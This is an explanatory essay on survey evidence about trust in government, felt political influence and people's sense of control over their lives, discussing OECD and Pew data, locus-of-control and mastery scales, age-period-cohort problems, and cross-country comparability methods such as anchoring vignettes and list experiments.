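There is only weak evidence that distrustful people withdraw from politics, as one would expect if distrust made them feel powerless. Citrin and Stoker report that falling trust doesn't appear to explain falling turnout in rich democracies, and that the case that distrust spurs people to act is, if anything, getting stronger. People are more likely to give money or contact officials when they fear a policy change they don't want. Pew Research Center's *Low trust in federal government across Americans' engagement levels*, based on a September 2025 survey, finds low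 trust among both the politically active and the inactive.

Distrust makes it hard for any government to ask for a sacrifice now in return for a benefit later. In one experiment that Citrin and Stoker describe, researchers asked people about a tax on pollution. They told some that tax cuts elsewhere would offset it, and others only that the government had promised such cuts. People who trusted the government supported the tax equally in both cases, but mistrustful people supported it less when the cuts were only promised, which is sensible if they expect broken promises.

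### Trust across the OECD

In the OECD's survey, trust in national government in rich democracies was about as high in 2025 as in 2021. *Drivers of trust over time* (OECD, 2026) compares the 18 countries that asked about it in all three waves. The average share of people with high or moderately high trust, meaning at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. Across all 33 member countries in the 2025 wave, 40% had this much trust and 43% had low or no trust.

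Trust changed much more in individual countries than it did on average. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose from 36% to 59% in Iceland and from 37% to 51% in Korea, but fell from 34% to 22% in France.

Trust also varies greatly between institutions. On average, 66% trust the armed forces, 63% the police and 54% the courts. Trust is lower in local government (46%), the civil service (45%), national parliaments (37%) and political parties (26%). This order suggests that trust doesn't come mainly from having a say, because citizens choose their members of parliament and can join a party but have almost no say in how an army or a court does its job. They seem to trust these institutions because they expect them to do that job properly. Parties exist to disagree with one another, so each is bound to displease much of the public. The OECD regards the pattern as normal in a democracy and calls it "skeptical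 trust".

### The 47-point gap

But people who feel they have a say are far more likely to trust the government. The OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) found that trust in the national government was 69% among people who think the political system lets people like them have a say, and 22% among those who think it doesn't. This gap averages 47 percentage points, but is 60 points in Australia and 36 in Chile. The gap is smaller, at 27 points, between people who are confident in their own ability to take part in politics and those who aren't.

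In announcing the results, the OECD (2026) called the feeling of having a voice "an important driver of trust". That may be true, but the gap doesn't show that feeling heard causes trust. Trust could also make people feel heard, since someone who already trusts the government may assume that it listens. The two questions also overlap in meaning, because many respondents think a government that ignores people like them isn't doing its job. And both questions use a scale from 0 to 10, so people who tend to pick high numbers will appear both to trust the government and to feel they have a voice.

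A third factor, such as having voted for the winning side, could also raise both trust and the feeling of having a say. Being on the winning side changes how people see politics in general. *On the Country's 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood* (Smith, Cooperman and Deane, 2026) reports that the share of US Republicans who felt their side was winning more often than losing rose from 15% in the last year of Biden's presidency to 60% after the first year of Trump's second term. In the OECD survey, 38% of people who voted for a governing party feel they have a say, against 25% of other people, and their trust is also higher, at 54% against 28%.

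However, voting for the winning side can't explain much of the gap. If government supporters and other voters are equally numerous, supporters make up about 60% of the people who feel they have a say and about 45% of the rest. Multiplying that 15-point difference by the 26-point difference in trust between supporters and other voters gives only about four points of the 47-point gap. The OECD's statistical models also adjust for party support, money worries, trust in other people and several other traits, and a link between feeling one has a say and trusting government remains. But these adjustments can't show which attitude came first.

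Changes over time are a little more informative. The share of people who feel they have a say has barely moved since 2021, while trust fell and recovered in nearly the same set of countries. So something other than feeling they have a say must have caused most of the change in trust. To find out whether having a say can raise trust, researchers would need to give a randomly chosen group a real say and compare their trust with everyone else's.

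### When trust and felt influence part

The OECD's averages allow a rough estimate of how many people hold each combination of views.

| | Trust the national government | Don't trust it, or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| **Feel they have a say** | 21% | 10% |
| **Feel they have no say** | 11% | 41% |

The remaining 17% chose the midpoint on having a say or gave no answer. So about a fifth of all people either trust the government but think it gives them no say, or feel they have a say but don't trust the government.

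Consider a retired nurse who never writes to her representative and doubts that anyone would read the letter. Her pension arrives on time, the hospital treated her husband well and the ministers seem competent. She gives the government a 7 for trust and the political system a 2 for letting her have a say. She doesn't feel the lack of a say as a loss, because she has never wanted to use one. Her trust depends on the government continuing to do well, and if it stopped, she might discover that she had no means of correcting it. (Surveys in some autocracies also find high trust, though there people may be afraid to give any other answer.)

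People can distrust government and still believe they can influence it. A tenants' organiser, for example, might think the housing ministry lies about its figures and favours developers. He might also be sure that people like him can change what government does, because last year he got a demolition order withdrawn by filling the council chamber three times. An analyst who looked only at the trust question would think he was alienated, but he might well stop campaigning if the ministry earned his trust.

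### What a fall in trust adds

When people feel less able to influence government, trust surveys help to show what they think has gone wrong. If trust has fallen too, they think government is doing badly as well as not listening, and they have little hope of changing that. Both measures have fallen in the United States, although the timing differed. Trust fell by about 50 points between 1964 and 1980, whereas efficacy, the sense of having influence, has fallen fastest since 2000. If trust falls but efficacy holds up, people are unhappy with those in charge but still expect to be able to replace or pressure them, as elections are meant to allow.

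Trust also helps to identify disappointment after a lost election. If felt influence and trust both drop only among the losing side, the election result is probably the cause. If felt influence also drops among the winners, as it did in the American efficacy data, the drop needs another explanation.

The most worrying combination for anyone looking for a gradual loss of human influence would be falling efficacy with steady or rising trust. People would notice that they had less say but not mind much, so few would try to get it back. A government that relied on AI to deliver excellent services while paying less attention to what citizens wanted might produce this combination. The OECD data do not show it. But satisfaction with administrative services rose from 64% to 67% between 2021 and 2025 while felt influence stayed flat, so people can evidently become happier with government services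 without feeling more able to influence government.

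## Have people come to feel less in control of their lives?

Young Americans have probably come to feel somewhat less in control of their lives since the 1990s. Older people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands feel more in control than people of the same age did about twenty years earlier. A well-known analysis of American students found a much larger decline between 1960 and 2002, but national surveys of school leavers don't show it.

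### Two scales

Reich and Infurna (2016), who edited a handbook on perceived control, date the field to a 1966 paper by the psychologist Julian Rotter. Rotter measured locus of control by asking people which statement they agreed with more in each of 29 pairs. In one pair, the internal statement is that "people's misfortunes result from the mistakes they make", and the external one is that bad luck is partly to blame. Six of the pairs are fillers to disguise the purpose of the test. Each external choice in the other 23 earns a point, so scores run from 0 (entirely internal) to 23 (entirely external).

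Leonard Pearlin and Carmi Schooler published their mastery scale in 1978. It has seven statements, of which five express helplessness ("I have little control over the things that happen to me") and two express confidence ("I can do just about anything I really set my mind to"). In the common version with four answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, each answer is scored from 1 to 4, so totals range from 7 to 28. Researchers reverse the scoring of the five helplessness statements so that a higher total means more mastery.

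Many of Rotter's pairs are about people in general, while Pearlin and Schooler's statements are all about the respondent. A student who has learned how strongly family background affects earnings might choose Rotter's external statements and still feel in charge of her own life.

### American students since 1960

Twenge, Zhang and Im (2004), in *It's Beyond My Control*, pooled 97 samples of college students (18,310 people) and 41 samples of children aged 9 to 14 (6,554 people), all from dissertation research. Their method works as follows:

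1. For each sample, record the average score and the year.
2. Plot the averages against the years and fit a straight line, giving larger samples more weight.
3. Multiply the slope of the line by the number of years to get the total change in the average.
4. Divide that change by the standard deviation of individual scores, a measure of how much people within a sample differ from one another.

Suppose average scores on Rotter's scale rise by 0.076 points a year, or about 3.2 points over 42 years. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the effect is 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.80 standard deviations. The yearly rise and standard deviation are invented, but 0.80 is the actual result. With these figures, the average student in 2002 would choose about three more external statements out of 23 than the average student in 1960.

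Twenge and colleagues found that both students and children became more external, by about 0.80 standard deviations. They calculated that the average student in 2002 was more external than about four in five students in the early 1960s. The two groups still overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from 2002 would be more external than one from the early 1960s about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed. Year accounts for only 14% of the variation in scores, so most of the variation is among students of the same era.

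A graph of sample averages makes the trend look even stronger. The college samples had about 190 students each, and averaging over that many people cancels out most of the differences between individuals, so the points lie much closer to the line than individual scores would. Twenge and colleagues divided the change by the spread of individual scores, because dividing by the spread of the averages would have greatly exaggerated the effect. The result, 0.80, is a large effect by the standards of psychology.

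The bigger problem is that the mix of students taking the tests probably changed. Dissertation writers usually test whichever students they can find, and American colleges admitted a much wider range of people in 2002 than in 1960. *Effect of social class on personal control beliefs* (John, 2023) discusses how beliefs about control differ by social class. A change in who goes to college could therefore change the average even if nobody's beliefs changed, but it can't explain the similar shift among children.

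Rotter's scale also includes items about politics. In one, people choose between the view that the average citizen can influence government decisions and the view that a few powerful people run the world. Americans' belief that government listens to them fell substantially between the 1950s and 2000, so part of the students' shift may be a loss of political efficacy rather than a loss of perceived control over their own lives.

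### School leavers since 1976

Monitoring the Future, a University of Michigan survey, has questioned a national sample of final-year high school students every year since 1976. Students rate eight statements about locus of control on a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree". In *Rethinking "Generation Me"*, Trzesniewski and Donnellan (2010) analysed responses from 477,380 of these students from 1976 to 2006 and found little evidence of meaningful change in locus of control, self-esteem, hopelessness or most of the other traits they examined.

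If the shift among college students had been steady, it would have amounted to about half a standard deviation between 1976 and 2002. A change of that size would almost certainly show up in a sample this large. So either most of the shift came before 1976, the college samples are misleading, or the two scales measure different things.

Twenge and Keith Campbell replied in *Birth Cohort Differences in the Monitoring the Future Dataset and Elsewhere* (2010). They pointed out that they had calculated their effect sizes using the variation among individuals, which is a good answer to the charge that averages exaggerate change. They also objected that Trzesniewski and Donnellan had analysed only 15% of the survey's variables. That matters for broad claims about a generation's character, but locus of control was among the variables analysed. The national samples are better evidence for the years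 after 1976 because they don't depend on which students a psychologist happened to recruit, but no comparable series covers the 1960s.

Scores on the eight-statement scale do seem to have changed since then. In *Why the Mental Health of Liberal Girls Sank First and Fastest*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt extended the results to about 2021 and found that they had moved "slightly but steadily" towards external control since the 1990s. Agreement with "Every time I try to get ahead, something or somebody stops me" rose throughout the 2010s, though the graph counts neutral answers as agreement. The spreadsheet *Monitoring the Future 1991-2020* gives yearly figures for another of the eight statements.

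| Agree that "people like me don't have much of a chance at a successful life" | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 8% | 5% |
| 1990 | 6% | 5% |
| 2000 | 9% | 5% |
| 2010 | 10% | 6% |
| 2019 | 14% | 10% |
| 2021 | 9% | 10% |

The spreadsheet also expresses the change between 2010 and 2019 as a rise of 42% among boys and 68% among girls. Both figures are correct, but they represent an increase of about four students in every hundred, and the great majority of school leavers still reject the statement. The boys' figure fell by five points between 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted both schools and the survey, so the current trend is unclear. Comparisons with later years will also need care because the survey changed its sampling design in 2024, according to ICPSR's *Monitoring the Future*, the archive page for that year's data.

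Haidt had expected the shift mainly among liberal girls. Two of the eight statements showed that pattern, but the full scale showed only a hint of it, and he concluded that boys and girls of all political views had become more external. He thinks this happened because American parents stopped letting children play unsupervised in the 1990s. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with any other change that began in that decade.

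### Adults in the United States and Europe

The best evidence on American adults comes from Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a long-running national study. *Age Variations in Cohort Differences in the United States* (Drewelies, Agrigoroaei and colleagues, 2018) compared people who took part in 1995–96 with a new sample from 2013–14. It matched 2,223 people from each sample by age and sex. Four statements measured mastery, and eight measured *perceived constraints*, the sense that things beyond one's control get in the way.

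Young and middle-aged adults reported less mastery in 2013–14 than their counterparts had 18 years earlier, and young adults also reported more constraints. Older adults reported the same mastery and fewer constraints. All these differences were small.

Older people in Germany have gained a greater sense of control. Drewelies and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of Berliners, mostly in their early to mid-seventies, in 1990–93 and 2013–14. The two groups felt equally able to shape their lives, but the later group felt less controlled by other people, by a full standard deviation. *Cohort differences in adult-life trajectories of internal and external control beliefs* (Gerstorf, Drewelies and colleagues, 2019) combined three German studies that interviewed the same people repeatedly between the ages of 61 and 85. People born early in the twentieth century felt less in control as they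 aged, while people born later started with a stronger sense of control and kept it.

*Perceived constraints in late midlife* found that Dutch people aged 55 to 65 also reported fewer constraints in 2012–13 than the same age group had twenty years before. In a 2018 idw press release, *Today's older adults perceive more control over their lives than earlier generations*, Denis Gerstorf expects later generations' advantage to shrink considerably as people approach death.

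More recent American data show a similar split by age. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the Health and Retirement Study, which follows Americans over 50 and their partners. The average sense of control was higher in 2018 than in 2006 in every age group except the youngest, 45 to 54, where it was slightly lower. Many in that youngest group are in the study only because they have an older partner, so they may not be typical of their age.

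The most recent national figures on young adults come from a September 2025 online survey of 2,009 Americans for the Archbridge Institute, a think tank. Overall, 90% agreed that they had agency, which the survey defined as the ability to control one's own life. Adults under 30 agreed less often than older people did, and all ages were least confident about money. A single survey can't show whether young adults feel less in control than young adults did in the past, and people are likely to agree with a statement that they have something as appealing as agency.

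### Age, period and cohort

Differences between generations are difficult to isolate because three things could cause them. An *age effect* comes from growing older, a *period effect* comes from the times and touches everyone alive, and a *cohort effect* comes from when a person was born. The three are tied together by simple arithmetic:

cohort (year of birth) = period (year of survey) − age

Take three people with invented scores out of 100 for sense of control.

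| Born | Score in 2000 | Score in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 60 (aged 50) | 60 (aged 65) |
| 1965 | 55 (aged 35) | 55 (aged 50) |
| 1980 | 50 (aged 20) | 50 (aged 35) |

One explanation is a pure cohort effect, in which each generation feels 5 points less in control than the one born 15 years before it, and nothing else matters. Another is that birth year has no effect, but people gain 5 points for every 15 years they age, and everyone loses 5 points between 2000 and 2015 because times have become harder. The person born in 1980 then gains 5 points from growing older and loses 5 from the harder times, so she stays at 50. The gain and loss also cancel out for the other two.

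Both explanations fit every number in the table, and so do any number of combinations of the two. More surveys would not help if the trends stayed linear, because each new year of data would fit the same equation. But if the first explanation is right, the person born in 1980 will still score 50 at age 65, whereas if the second is right and times stop getting harder, her score will rise as she ages.

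To separate the effects of age, period and birth cohort, researchers have to make an assumption, such as that one of the three effects is zero. Drewelies and colleagues write that they largely ignored period effects, so what they call cohort differences might partly be the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. Twenge and colleagues treated birth cohort and period as a single influence. Monitoring the Future holds age constant by surveying only school leavers of roughly the same age, but it can't separate cohort effects from period effects either.

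Data on the same people over time can at least separate change within a person from change between groups. In the Health and Retirement Study, 57% of people had a lower sense of control at the end than at the start, and only 27% had a higher one. Yet the averages for most age groups rose. Individuals tended to lose control as they aged, while a 70-year-old in 2018 felt more in control than a 70-year-old had in 2006. (Some of that rise may be due to survival, since people who felt more in control were less likely to die during the study.)

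In the MIDUS results, young and old people's sense of control moved in opposite directions, so a period effect that changed everyone's equally can't explain them. A recession that hurt young workers more than pensioners could explain the difference. The evidence therefore supports a modest decline among recent groups of young Americans, but not the claim that their generation will feel less in control for life. Testing that claim would require surveying the same people when they are 50.

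### Lost confidence or accurate perception

Some changes in felt control match real changes in people's lives. Women in the MIDUS comparison reported fewer constraints in 2013–14 than women had in 1995–96, after two decades in which their education and job prospects improved. Men reported no change. Differences in education, income and money worries also accounted for much of the change in older adults' sense of constraint. Single events can affect felt control too. *Personality growth after relationship losses* found that women, though not men, believed more strongly in external control in the first year after separating from a partner.

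The link between sense of control and health is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found that people in the top quarter for sense of control had a 21% lower risk of dying than those in the bottom quarter, after adjusting for self-rated health and other factors. They suggest that public health programmes should try to strengthen people's sense of control. But serious illness takes away control, and people may notice that loss before the illness affects their answers to a survey's health questions. A falling score could then accurately reflect declining health rather than contribute to it.

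The evidence that young adults' lower sense of mastery accurately reflects their circumstances is weaker than one might expect. Among young men, all the factors that Drewelies and colleagues measured, including income and trouble paying bills, accounted for less than 5% of the difference. The rest could reflect a loss of confidence or real changes that the study didn't measure, such as housing costs or insecure work. Drewelies and colleagues say that their data can't establish how much control people actually had.

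Believing in external forces doesn't always mean lacking confidence. In *Internal-External Control and Competent and Innovative Behavior Among Negro College Students*, Lao pointed out that the external forces in Rotter's scale are mainly chance, luck and fate. Discrimination was a real and systematic obstacle for black students in the United States of the 1960s, and Lao argued that recognising it might motivate them rather than discourage them. These students might blame the system for their difficulties and still be quite sure of their own ability. Researchers who count every external answer as a sign of helplessness would therefore misjudge them.

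Newer measures separate some of these ideas. In *Constructing General Human Agency Indicators (GHAIs) and a General Personal Agency Scale*, D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn (2024) started with 30 MIDUS questions that resembled those in earlier research on agency. They used statistical tests to find which questions grouped together, and dropped the rest. They ended up with a nine-question scale of *personal agency*, the ability to pursue one's goals by one's own efforts, and a second set that combines six of those questions with three on whether people achieve what they want. Someone who feels capable but keeps failing would score differently on the two parts of the second set. But her answers about achievement would also be self-reports, and could be wrong in the same way as her answers about control.

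D'Italia and Okulicz-Kozaryn found nothing in MIDUS that matched earlier questions about *collective agency*, a group's ability to reach shared goals. This is a large gap for anyone trying to detect a loss of human influence. A couple might feel fully in charge of their home, savings and health, and their personal control scores could stay the same even if their town lost any say over its water supply.

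## Can answers about control be compared between countries?

Survey answers can't reliably show whether people in one country feel more in control than people in another. Respondents use different standards to answer the same question, and some under authoritarian rule hide what they think. In a 2002 survey, people in China reported more say in government than people in Mexico, but the order reversed once researchers adjusted for each group's standards. Comparisons within one country are usually more reliable, though standards differ there too.

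### Two global questions

The World Values Survey, run by an international network of social scientists, has the longest global record. Its interviewers say that some people feel they have completely free choice and control over their lives, while others feel that "what they do has no real effect on what happens to them". They then ask how much freedom of choice and control the respondent has over "the way your life turns out", from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). The blog post *Who Feels Free* (Exploring the Problem Space, 2022) reprints the full wording. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Verme (2008)* lists 267,870 respondents in 74 countries between 1981 and 2004. In the seventh wave, interviewers asked the question of 1,200 people in Iraq in 2018 and 1,200 in Czechia in 2022, according to the World Values Survey's catalogue entries *How much freedom of choice and control (Q48)*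 (2023). The pandemic began between those two surveys, so even answers from the same wave may reflect very different circumstances.

The Gallup World Poll asks whether people are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) reports that 82% were satisfied in the median country of the 138 surveyed in 2025, up from 71% in 2006 and a low of 65% in 2008. Among the 108 countries surveyed in both 2006 and 2025, satisfaction rose by at least ten points in 54 and fell by at least ten in only eight. The biggest rises were in and around the former Eastern Bloc, including a 54-point rise in Kosovo. Satisfaction fell by 16 points in the United States, 15 in France and 13 in the United Kingdom.

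The same person can answer the Gallup and World Values Survey questions differently. A monk who has given up most of his choices may tell Gallup that he is satisfied with the freedom he has left, but he might give the World Values Survey a 2. The World Values Survey question also requires one number for both freedom of choice and control over results, even when the two differ. For example, a shopkeeper in Beirut may be free to take up any trade she likes and then lose her savings when the currency collapses.

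Gallup's country ranking does not closely follow political freedom. Freedom House, which rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, gives very low scores to Vietnam, Cambodia, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, yet satisfaction is above 90% in all four. Greece scores well, but satisfaction there is 48%. Gallup's trend also does not match the two decades of global decline that Freedom House has recorded.

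Gallup gives several reasons why the two might differ. Its question is about day-to-day personal freedom, which someone can have without a free press or a fair vote. Satisfaction is also closely related to how people feel about their household income, and Greeks have had a long economic crisis. In highly restricted countries, people may feel pressure to say they are satisfied. These reasons could all apply even if everyone understood the question. But people may also judge their freedom against different standards. A Kosovar who remembers the 1990s may say they are satisfied with less freedom than a Parisian who has always lived in a free country would accept.

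Health surveys show how far standards can distort a ranking. Amartya Sen pointed out that people in Kerala, the Indian state with the highest literacy and longevity, report more illness than people elsewhere in India, and that Americans report even more. People in Bihar, where medical care is poor and lives are shorter, report the least. A ranking based on these answers would make Bihar the healthiest of the three.

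### Measurement invariance

Researchers describe the problem with a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer:

answer = intercept + loading × true level + error

The *true level* is how much control the person really feels, which may differ from how much she has. The *loading* is how many points her answer rises when her true level rises by one. The *intercept* is a fixed amount that people in her country add to their answers regardless of their true level, perhaps because they find complaining rude. The *error* is the effect of anything accidental on her answer, such as a bad mood. A question has *measurement invariance* between two countries if the intercept and loading are the same in both.

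Take three countries with invented numbers.

| | Average true level | Intercept | Loading | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| **Country B** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| **Country C** | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |

People in B feel less in control than people in A but give higher answers because their intercept is two points higher, so a researcher can't compare the two countries' averages. The researcher can still compare gaps within each country. If graduates in both A and B feel one point more in control than non-graduates, their answers will be one point higher in both countries, because the extra two points in B apply to graduates and non-graduates alike. In C, the same gap would appear as half a point, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that education matters less there.

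So equal loadings are enough to compare countries on the size of gaps between groups, or on how strongly a sense of control is associated with other factors, such as income. Comparing national averages also requires equal intercepts. Where a question offers only a few ordered answers, researchers also check the *thresholds*, the points at which people switch from one answer to the next. To detect a loss of influence, it is often more useful to compare a country with its own past, which is valid as long as the country's standards haven't shifted.

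To test for invariance, researchers need several questions about the same attitude. They look at how the answers correlate in each country and whether one question gets high or low scores relative to the others. With a single question, they can't distinguish a high intercept from a high true level. The World Values Survey and Gallup each rely on a single question, so this test can't show that their answers are comparable between countries. A scale with several statements, such as the mastery scale, can at least be tested.

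Political efficacy questions have a mixed record in comparisons between countries. In 2015 Xena tested whether five of them, which the European Social Survey had asked in 21 countries in 2002, measured the same attitudes in each country. The link between answers and the underlying attitude was fairly stable across countries for the two questions on external efficacy, but varied widely for the three on internal efficacy. The set failed even a relaxed version of the test, so its scores aren't a sound basis for ranking European countries.

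The questions that grew out of the 1987 American pilot study did better. In 2012 researchers asked ten of them in online samples in the United States and Britain and found almost full invariance, with British respondents scoring lower on both internal and external efficacy. But the model fitted badly until they allowed for the way people answer negatively phrased statements, such as "people like me don't have any say". The United States and Britain share a language and much of their political vocabulary, so this result is weak evidence of how the questions would work in Indonesia.

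Culture may particularly affect answers to questions about agency. Alkire notes that most indicators of agency are correlated with individualism, so individualist countries tend to score higher. She recommends a measure from self-determination theory in psychology, which covers autonomy in one area of life at a time. Studies up to 2008 had found this measure comparable across cultures, partly because it describes autonomy in a way that both individualist and collectivist cultures value.

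### Does a failed test matter?

Some prominent users of the World Values Survey think their colleagues take invariance tests too seriously. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart (2015) argue that a measure should be judged mainly by whether it correlates with the outside variables it should, and not only by whether its questions correlate with one another in the same way in every country. Their example is *emancipative values*, an index of how much people prize freedom of choice, equality and having a voice. They argue that its components can fail to correlate with one another among individuals and still have strong links with other variables at the country level. In a reply that appears in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complained that scholars throw out measures that have "meaningful, important and powerful" links of this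 kind.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance*, add a mathematical argument that the test can fail even when people in both countries understand the questions in the same way. A scale from 1 to 10 has a ceiling, so in a country where nearly everybody answers 8, 9 or 10, the answers have little room to vary. The connections between questions then look weaker than in a country where answers spread out. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, offer a proof that a difference in averages on such scales can cause failures by itself.

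The ceiling argument is a good reason not to treat a failed test as proof that people misunderstood a question, but it is a weaker reason to trust the averages. People's answers may cluster near the top of a scale because they feel very much in control or because they tend to choose high numbers, and the ceiling argument gives us no way to tell which.

Critics of Welzel's approach point out that a correlation between countries' scores and another measure means little unless the scores were comparable in the first place. If people in some countries tend to answer every question cheerfully, they will report both more freedom and more life satisfaction, and the two will correlate across countries even if neither figure is accurate. Gallup finds that satisfaction with freedom has risen along with life satisfaction in the former Eastern Bloc. This could reflect a real improvement in people's lives,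 but a change in how people answer surveys could produce the same pattern. A stronger check would use a measure that doesn't depend on self-reports.

### Drinking water in China and Mexico

Anchoring vignettes measure people's standards directly. A vignette is a short description of an invented person, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) tried the method on political efficacy in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican states in June 2002.

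Respondents said how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The answers ran from "no say at all" (1) through "little", "some" and "a lot" to "unlimited say" (5). They then answered the same question about five people who all lack clean drinking water. From most to least say, as the researchers intended them:

1. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win.
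2. Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the parties before an election.
3. Jane could vote for an opposition party that has promised to act, but thinks it futile because the government is sure to win.
4. Toshiro's local leaders could do something, but have said that industrial development comes first.
5. Moses can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

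In the raw answers, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. With age, sex and education held constant, the gap was large, at 0.67 standard deviations. This result is hard to believe because Mexican voters had recently removed the party that had ruled them for decades, in an election that observers widely judged fair, and nothing like that had happened in China.

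The simplest correction ignores the words a person chose and records only where she places herself among the characters. With three vignettes, she scores 1 if she rates herself below the lowest character, 2 if level with that character, 3 if between the lowest and the middle one, and so on up to 7 if above the highest. With five vignettes, the scale runs to 11. The example below uses two invented respondents and only three characters, Moses, Jane and Alison.

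| | Respondent in China | Respondent in Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| **Own say** | Some (3) | Little (2) |
| **Moses** | Little (2) | None (1) |
| **Jane** | A lot (4) | Little (2) |
| **Alison** | Unlimited (5) | A lot (4) |
| **Corrected score** | 3 | 4 |

The Chinese respondent chose the higher answer for herself, but she rated herself between Moses and Jane, which scores 3. The Mexican respondent rated herself level with Jane, which scores 4. Scores can be less exact when a respondent gives Moses and Jane the same answer. If the Mexican respondent had also given Moses "little", she would be level with both, and her score could be anything from 2 to 4.

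Correcting everyone in this way reversed the ranking, putting the Mexicans ahead. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses. A statistical model that uses the vignettes to estimate each group's thresholds also put the Chinese below the Mexicans, by 0.36 standard deviations. The model showed that the raw answers were misleading because the Chinese needed much less influence before they would call it "little say" instead of "no say at all", and their thresholds for the other answers were lower too.

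King and colleagues could check the method properly on eyesight, which can be measured objectively. Surveys in China and Slovakia asked people how well they could recognise someone across a road, and half of the respondents also read an eye chart. The Chinese respondents did considerably worse on the chart. The raw survey answers showed no significant difference between the countries, but the vignette-corrected answers matched the chart results.

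### Where vignettes can fail

Political efficacy has no objective test comparable to an eye chart for vision. The main evidence that the China–Mexico correction worked is that it produced the result the researchers expected. Their reasons for expecting it were sound but concerned how much influence people actually have. Someone with no real influence may sincerely feel that she has some, and a method that always matched felt influence to actual influence could not identify cases where the two differ.

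The correction also depends on two assumptions. The first, *response consistency*, is that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the characters. Somebody who feels inferior to the characters might demand more of herself before claiming "a lot of say". The second, *vignette equivalence*, is that everyone sees a given character as having the same amount of say, even if they describe it in different words. This fails if some readers think about elections while others wonder whether Imelda knows anybody on the council.

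*Slipping anchor* (2011) rejected both after testing them on older English people's reports of their physical and mental functioning, for which objective measures were available. Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, gave a national sample of 1,765 Americans three efficacy vignettes about speeding cars and four vignettes about health. Even with ties allowed, only 79% ranked the efficacy characters in the expected order, compared with 89% for the health characters. Most of the efficacy mistakes involved the same pair: a person who doesn't contact the local official because it seems hopeless, and one who writes and gets a form letter back. Some respondents may have found the form letter more insulting than silence.

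The Chinese and Mexican data look worse on this test. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, compared several vignette studies. When ties are counted as errors, respondents in King's study put the average pair of characters in the expected order only 43% of the time, compared with 72% in a study of how Africans judge democracy. Lin and Lee also split the variation in average ratings into differences between characters and differences between countries. In King's data, 90% of the variation was between countries, so a character's average rating depended far more on the respondents' country than on the character. In a study that asked people in nine European countries to place parties on a left–right scale, only 11% was between countries.

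Lin and Lee read the 90% as a sign that the two countries used the answer scale very differently, which is what King and colleagues claimed. It could also mean that respondents in the two countries understood the stories differently. An opposition candidate about to unseat the incumbent is a familiar figure in Mexico, but many Chinese respondents had never seen one. The size of the correction adds to the doubt, because it moved China by about one standard deviation relative to Mexico, while the model put Alison only two-thirds of a standard deviation above Moses. The vignettes are strong evidence that the raw ranking is untrustworthy, but weaker evidence that the corrected gap is accurate.

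Standards also differ within countries. Grol-Prokopczyk found that black and Hispanic Americans rated the same characters' say 0.35 to 0.4 standard deviations higher than white Americans did. Black and white Americans now score about the same on external efficacy in the ANES data. If black respondents judge their own say as generously as they judged the characters', equal scores could hide a weaker sense of influence among them. This is only a possibility, because the ANES statements use a different answer format. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, which uses evidence from Qatar, argues that researchers have focused on differences between groups and neglected differences between individuals who share a culture.

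### Fear and self-censorship

People in authoritarian countries may also give high scores because they are afraid to criticize the government. The Asian Barometer, a survey of 14 Asian countries, asked people between 2001 and 2016 how much confidence they had in six government institutions. Respondents in China and Vietnam trusted between 4.4 and 5.3 of them on average, while those in Japan and Taiwan trusted 2 to 2.6, according to The Strategist's *The dictator’s two dilemmas* (2020).

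A *list experiment* lets people express a risky opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Researchers give a random half of the sample three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half gets the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the national government". If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. If 85% say they trust the government when asked directly, about 25 points of that are probably due to fear or politeness.

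Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found a gap of about that size in an online survey in China. On four standard measures of support for the regime, direct questions produced figures roughly 25 percentage points higher than list experiments. Timothy Frye and colleagues found a much smaller gap in Russia in early 2015. Their list experiments put support for Vladimir Putin at around 80%, within ten points of the figure from direct questions. Fear therefore inflates answers by very different amounts in different places, so subtracting a standard amount would not correct them all.

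List experiments are also imprecise. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error is typically around eight points, compared with two or three for a direct question. People may undercount when a list gets longer, which would exaggerate the hidden opposition. Frye and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested lists with no sensitive statement.

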